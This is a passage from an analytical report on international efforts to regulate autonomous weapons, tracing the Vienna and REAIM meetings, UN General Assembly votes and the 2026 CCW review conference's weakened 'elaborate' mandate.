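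In Strasbourg, Tallis said he was the first defence industry representative to speak in the series, but that he was speaking for himself. He argued that commanders have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates they have trained, tested and come to trust, and that delegating many of those tasks to a machine is not significantly different. A pilot who fires a missile at a target beyond visual range already delegates a task to a machine. Tallis added that being in an arms race is bad but losing one to authoritarian states would be worse, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Pre 10* (2025).

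Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE disputed the comparison with human subordinates. She said a soldier can work out what a commander would want when circumstances change, but a machine-learning system cannot do so reliably. Such systems also adapt, drift and behave differently in new settings, so a successful test may reveal little about later behaviour. She added that armed forces usually buy them already trained, often on data that does not match the conditions of use.

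Much of this disagreement is about evidence. Tallis's case for delegation would be good if testing reliably predicted how a system would behave in combat, but Kaspersen gave reasons to doubt that it does. Tallis's best example also supports regulation. In Oslo he said that armed forces would use autonomous targeting mainly in places without civilians, such as the wide zone between the front lines in Ukraine. Austria wants a rule limiting where an army may use the weapon, which would turn that expectation into an obligation.

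Tallis agreed with Austria that the effects of an autonomous weapon must be foreseeable and that people must be able to control it, and he described ethics as a competitive advantage for his company. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, had called this "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who helped to develop the atomic bomb, as a warning to agree on rules in time. Austria had been using the comparison since Vienna. Tallis agreed that it might be such a moment, but he drew a different conclusion and recommended an article in which his boss called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

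Austria's sessions gave industry a hearing, but they did not show that industry would join in seeking a treaty. People can agree on the qualities a weapon should have without agreeing that international law should require those qualities.

### How the REAIM summits differ

Austria describes the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) as complementary to its own efforts. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023, and a second summit followed in Seoul in September 2024. REAIM also brings together governments and other sectors, but it covers every military use of AI and seeks agreement on responsible conduct, not a treaty. A government can therefore take part without accepting a ban on any weapon. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) reports that Ernst Noorman, a Dutch ambassador, called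 REAIM an "incubator for ideas" at the Riyadh session. Some of these ideas go well beyond voluntary good practice. For example, UNODA's *Responsible by Design* records that the expert commission set up by the Dutch and South Korean governments has recommended prohibiting AI from autonomously selecting and engaging targets.

### Whether Vienna drew effort away from Geneva

Small foreign ministries have few disarmament specialists, and time spent in Vienna leaves them less for the CCW. The political worry was that governments expecting a treaty elsewhere might stop looking for a compromise in Geneva. Tallinn and Aguirre openly wanted states to move on. Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argued that the purpose of the conference was to push states to break with the existing discussions, according to the center's *The Way Forward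 on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024).

As chair of the Geneva expert group, Robert in den Bosch had the most reason to complain about the Vienna conference, but he spoke in favour of it. In *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he called the earlier regional conferences "of immense value" and hoped that the exchanges in Vienna would "energize our discussion" in Geneva. A guest speaker is unlikely to criticize his hosts, so his praise is weak evidence, but the schedule also suggests that the conference did not get in the way of the Geneva talks. It took two days between the expert group's March session and its next one, due from 26 to 30 August, with informal consultations planned for May and June.

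He also reports that at the March session in Geneva, some delegations wanted a precise definition of autonomous weapons, some would accept a general description, and others thought the group needed neither. Seven years after the group first met, delegations still disagreed about whether existing law was sufficient. The Vienna conference can hardly have caused this deadlock, but it did not resolve it.

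In den Bosch replied to those who wanted to leave that "the important actors" in the field were taking part in his group. Noorman expanded on this in Riyadh, saying that having all the large military states in the room makes agreement harder but makes any agreement they reach much more effective. That is the best argument for the CCW, if those states are willing to agree to something.

Austria supported wider discussions alongside the expert group's talks in Geneva. Before the conference, Kmentt said the issue needed a broader discussion than the group's mandate allowed, with more states and civil society, according to VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Two years later, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) told Asian and Pacific governments that a single forum was not enough because the Geneva talks concentrate on the law of war and give too little attention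 to human rights, the spread of the weapons and the risks to peace. In the same speech, he also said he hoped the expert group's draft text would become the basis for negotiations, and he invited all states to the CCW's review conference, as observers if necessary.

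## What became of the treaty demand at the United Nations

After 2023, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons pushed for it in two UN forums. They easily won every vote in the General Assembly, which decides by majority, but the Assembly cannot require any state to negotiate. In the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision, they failed to open treaty negotiations at the November 2026 review conference.

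### The General Assembly's resolutions

On 22 December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Austria had led the drafting of the resolution, which contained no demand for a treaty. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the problems the weapons raise and to invite contributions from regional organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry.

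CARICOM, the Ibero-American states and Austria all sent their conference texts for the Secretary-General's report, A/79/88, which came out in the summer of 2024. Opponents of a treaty contributed on the same terms, so the report is better read as a collection of positions than as an endorsement of any of them. In the conclusions, António Guterres repeated his own call for a treaty by 2026.

The Assembly then arranged informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Every UN member could take part, whether or not it belonged to the CCW. The Assembly also opened them to the ICRC, regional organisations and civil society, including scientists and industry. A campaign group could therefore speak without the consent of every government present. The consultations had no mandate to draft a treaty.

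Draft resolutions on the subject go first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. Its votes show how the demand grew:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the committee supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completing the text under discussion in the CCW, "with a view to future negotiation" |
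| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Stop Killer Robots (2025) highlighted the mention of negotiation in the 2025 draft. The committee dropped the word "future" on 29 October 2026. The full Assembly votes on the committee's drafts afterwards, usually in December.

Support hardly changed over the four years, while the request became much stronger. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025 and 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists five opponents: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. India, which voted against in 2023, is not among them.

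The 163 governments that voted in favour may not all want a treaty. An "instrument" need not be legally binding, and a government that wants to keep the subject in the CCW could vote to send it back there.

### How much of this came from the conferences

Some of the conferences' effects are easy to trace. In the preamble to resolution 78/241, the Assembly acknowledged the contribution of international and regional conferences, including those in Costa Rica and in Trinidad and Tobago. CARICOM took its declaration to the First Committee within weeks of adopting it. Trinidad and Tobago joined the CCW ten months after its conference, although the July 2023 workshop may also have contributed.

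The committee's first vote, with 164 in favour, came before the conferences in Freetown and Vienna, and the number in favour was almost the same in 2026. Those two conferences may have helped to hold the majority together, but they did not enlarge it. The effect of the Belén and Port of Spain conferences on the majority cannot be measured because there was no earlier vote on the subject.

Governments did become more willing to negotiate within the CCW, but probably more because they had a specific draft to discuss than because of a communiqué that was by then two or three years old. From 2024 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text", a draft of what an instrument might contain, which he revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.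 A year later more than 70 states had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these, 66 were CCW parties, according to a campaign briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026).

### The proposals before the review conference

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's statement to the conference's preparatory committee (United Nations 2026, transcript). Before that, the United States and Russia deleted or weakened widely supported passages, Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Magnus Løvold's articles are the most detailed account of the negotiations, but he works for Lex International Fund, which wants a treaty, and he judges the result as a participant in the campaign.

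The group's mandate ended that year, so the review conference had to decide what would follow. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the group negotiate a new protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027 and submit a draft that year. Their proposal referred the negotiators to the elements in the expert group's report and did not itself specify which weapons to prohibit.

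On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. His plan had only five more days of negotiation than the seven states wanted, but it gave reluctant governments an extra year. Stop Killer Robots continued to insist on one year and told states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol.

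Estimates of how many countries support a treaty vary with the source and with which countries it includes. Løvold gives 130, from Automated Decision Research's list, which includes countries outside the CCW. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and news agencies reported about 100. A two-thirds majority of the CCW's 128 parties is 86, so if nearly all of the 98 were parties, a forum with a two-thirds rule could have opened negotiations that week.

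### The dispute over observers

Russia first raised a procedural question about when observers could speak. On 12 and 13 November, days before the conference, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting an agenda because Russia wanted new limits on observers. Its main target was the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

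Løvold (2026) sets out Russia's terms in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*. Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the chair would have to stop the segment. For example, if the EU criticised Russia in the first speech, Russia could complain, and the ICRC and every campaign group still waiting would lose their turn.

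Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other members objected that it would take power away from the conference's president. The United Kingdom said that giving observers a slot at the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States also objected to Russia's terms, although both governments opposed a treaty.

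On 16 November, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda at the review conference's opening session, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The talks then went off camera. It is unclear whether the parties settled the dispute, or on what terms. In November 2024, they got around a similar dispute by holding their entire annual meeting informally, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

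Governments were debating the proposed negotiations by Tuesday, so the procedural fight did not use up the week, as some diplomats had feared it would. But they worked out the mandate's final wording in private. By the last day in Geneva, campaigners, who had spoken in the same sessions as governments in Vienna, were giving their reactions to reporters on the sidelines.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

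A clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028 early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording from there:

- By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for text that is not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
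- On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework convention.
- During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
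- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the last two phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The conference ended after 4:00 with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Whether the instrument will be legally binding remains open.

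### Whether the result was progress

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, presented the outcome as progress. He said the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). That is close to the two-tier approach. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. A diplomat who attended defended the outcome more grudgingly in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), saying that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that one "remains a possibility, and with a short-term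 mandate".

Earlier mandates give this view some support. In 2021 the parties asked the expert group only for "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and they now want the instrument itself.

The verb may also matter less than campaigners suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. Unlike the Assembly, however, the CCW's parties did not specify a convention or similar instrument, and they also removed the reference to prohibitions, so Thöni's description of the work ahead is a hope about how states will use the mandate.

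Campaigners called the result a failure. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision pushed the problem back by two years. Their best argument is that Russia and the United States can each refuse a binding text in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026, since the mandate adds no consequences for refusing.

Brazil had sponsored the one-year proposal, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued for compromise on the last day. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," he said (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). Without a new mandate, the expert group would have had no further work. That would have been a setback for the CCW, but perhaps not for the treaty, because its supporters would have had a much clearer reason to negotiate elsewhere.

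The result is a very small step towards a treaty. The mandate commits states to produce a document, but Russia and the United States could fulfil it with the voluntary guidelines they already prefer.

### The case for voluntary guidelines

Washington and Moscow maintain that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. On that view, armed forces need guidelines for applying the law well, and these can be updated as the technology changes. Both governments have also argued that the weapons can reduce civilian casualties. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the motive is more self-interested, as leading developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions.

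Treaty supporters reply that states interpret existing law differently. Voluntary guidelines would not settle those differences, because a government could ignore any guideline it disagreed with. The CCW expert group's non-binding principles of 2019 did not end the argument about whether the law needs clarifying.

If Russia and the United States followed guidelines, these might change more on the battlefield than a treaty that neither had joined. But Russia's conduct in Geneva gives little reason to expect it to follow them. It resisted even the word "restrictions" in a text whose legal force was undecided.

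### A treaty made outside the CCW

The day before the conference opened, Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wanted Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process". Her models were the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

Both treaties followed disappointing results in the CCW. In May 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada held a conference in Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return the following year to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft. Governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines attended as an observer and could speak. In December,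 122 states signed the treaty.

Norway began the second process after the CCW's November 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. In February 2007, 46 states declared in Oslo that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Campaigners took part in the meetings that followed, and 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

The Oslo declaration had no more legal force than the communiqués from Belén and Freetown. But it came with a deadline and a government prepared to organise negotiations outside the CCW, and the conferences of 2023 and 2024 produced neither.

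China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have stayed out of both treaties. Campaigners hoped that stigma would restrain them anyway, but Russia has used both weapons in the war in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both.

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which borders all five. Around 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, but governments that left it because of Russia would probably hesitate to accept a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia was free to build.

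Autonomous weapons would also be harder to control. An army can count its landmines and destroy them, but a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Many such weapons would remain legal under a two-tier treaty, and a state's compliance would often depend on how its forces used them, which outsiders would find difficult to check.

The General Assembly could also adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have enough votes to do something similar, but they do not yet have a finished text.

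In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark urged states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", apparently meaning the Assembly. Only two months earlier, the institute had co-sponsored a forum in New York with partners including six governments and the ICRC. Ministers and UN officials at the forum called for negotiations in the CCW.

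No government appears to have announced a separate process by early December 2026. Not all treaty supporters want to leave the CCW, and the new mandate gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until 2028. Løvold warned of this during the talks, telling Reuters that the draft looked designed to keep them "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process for years to come".
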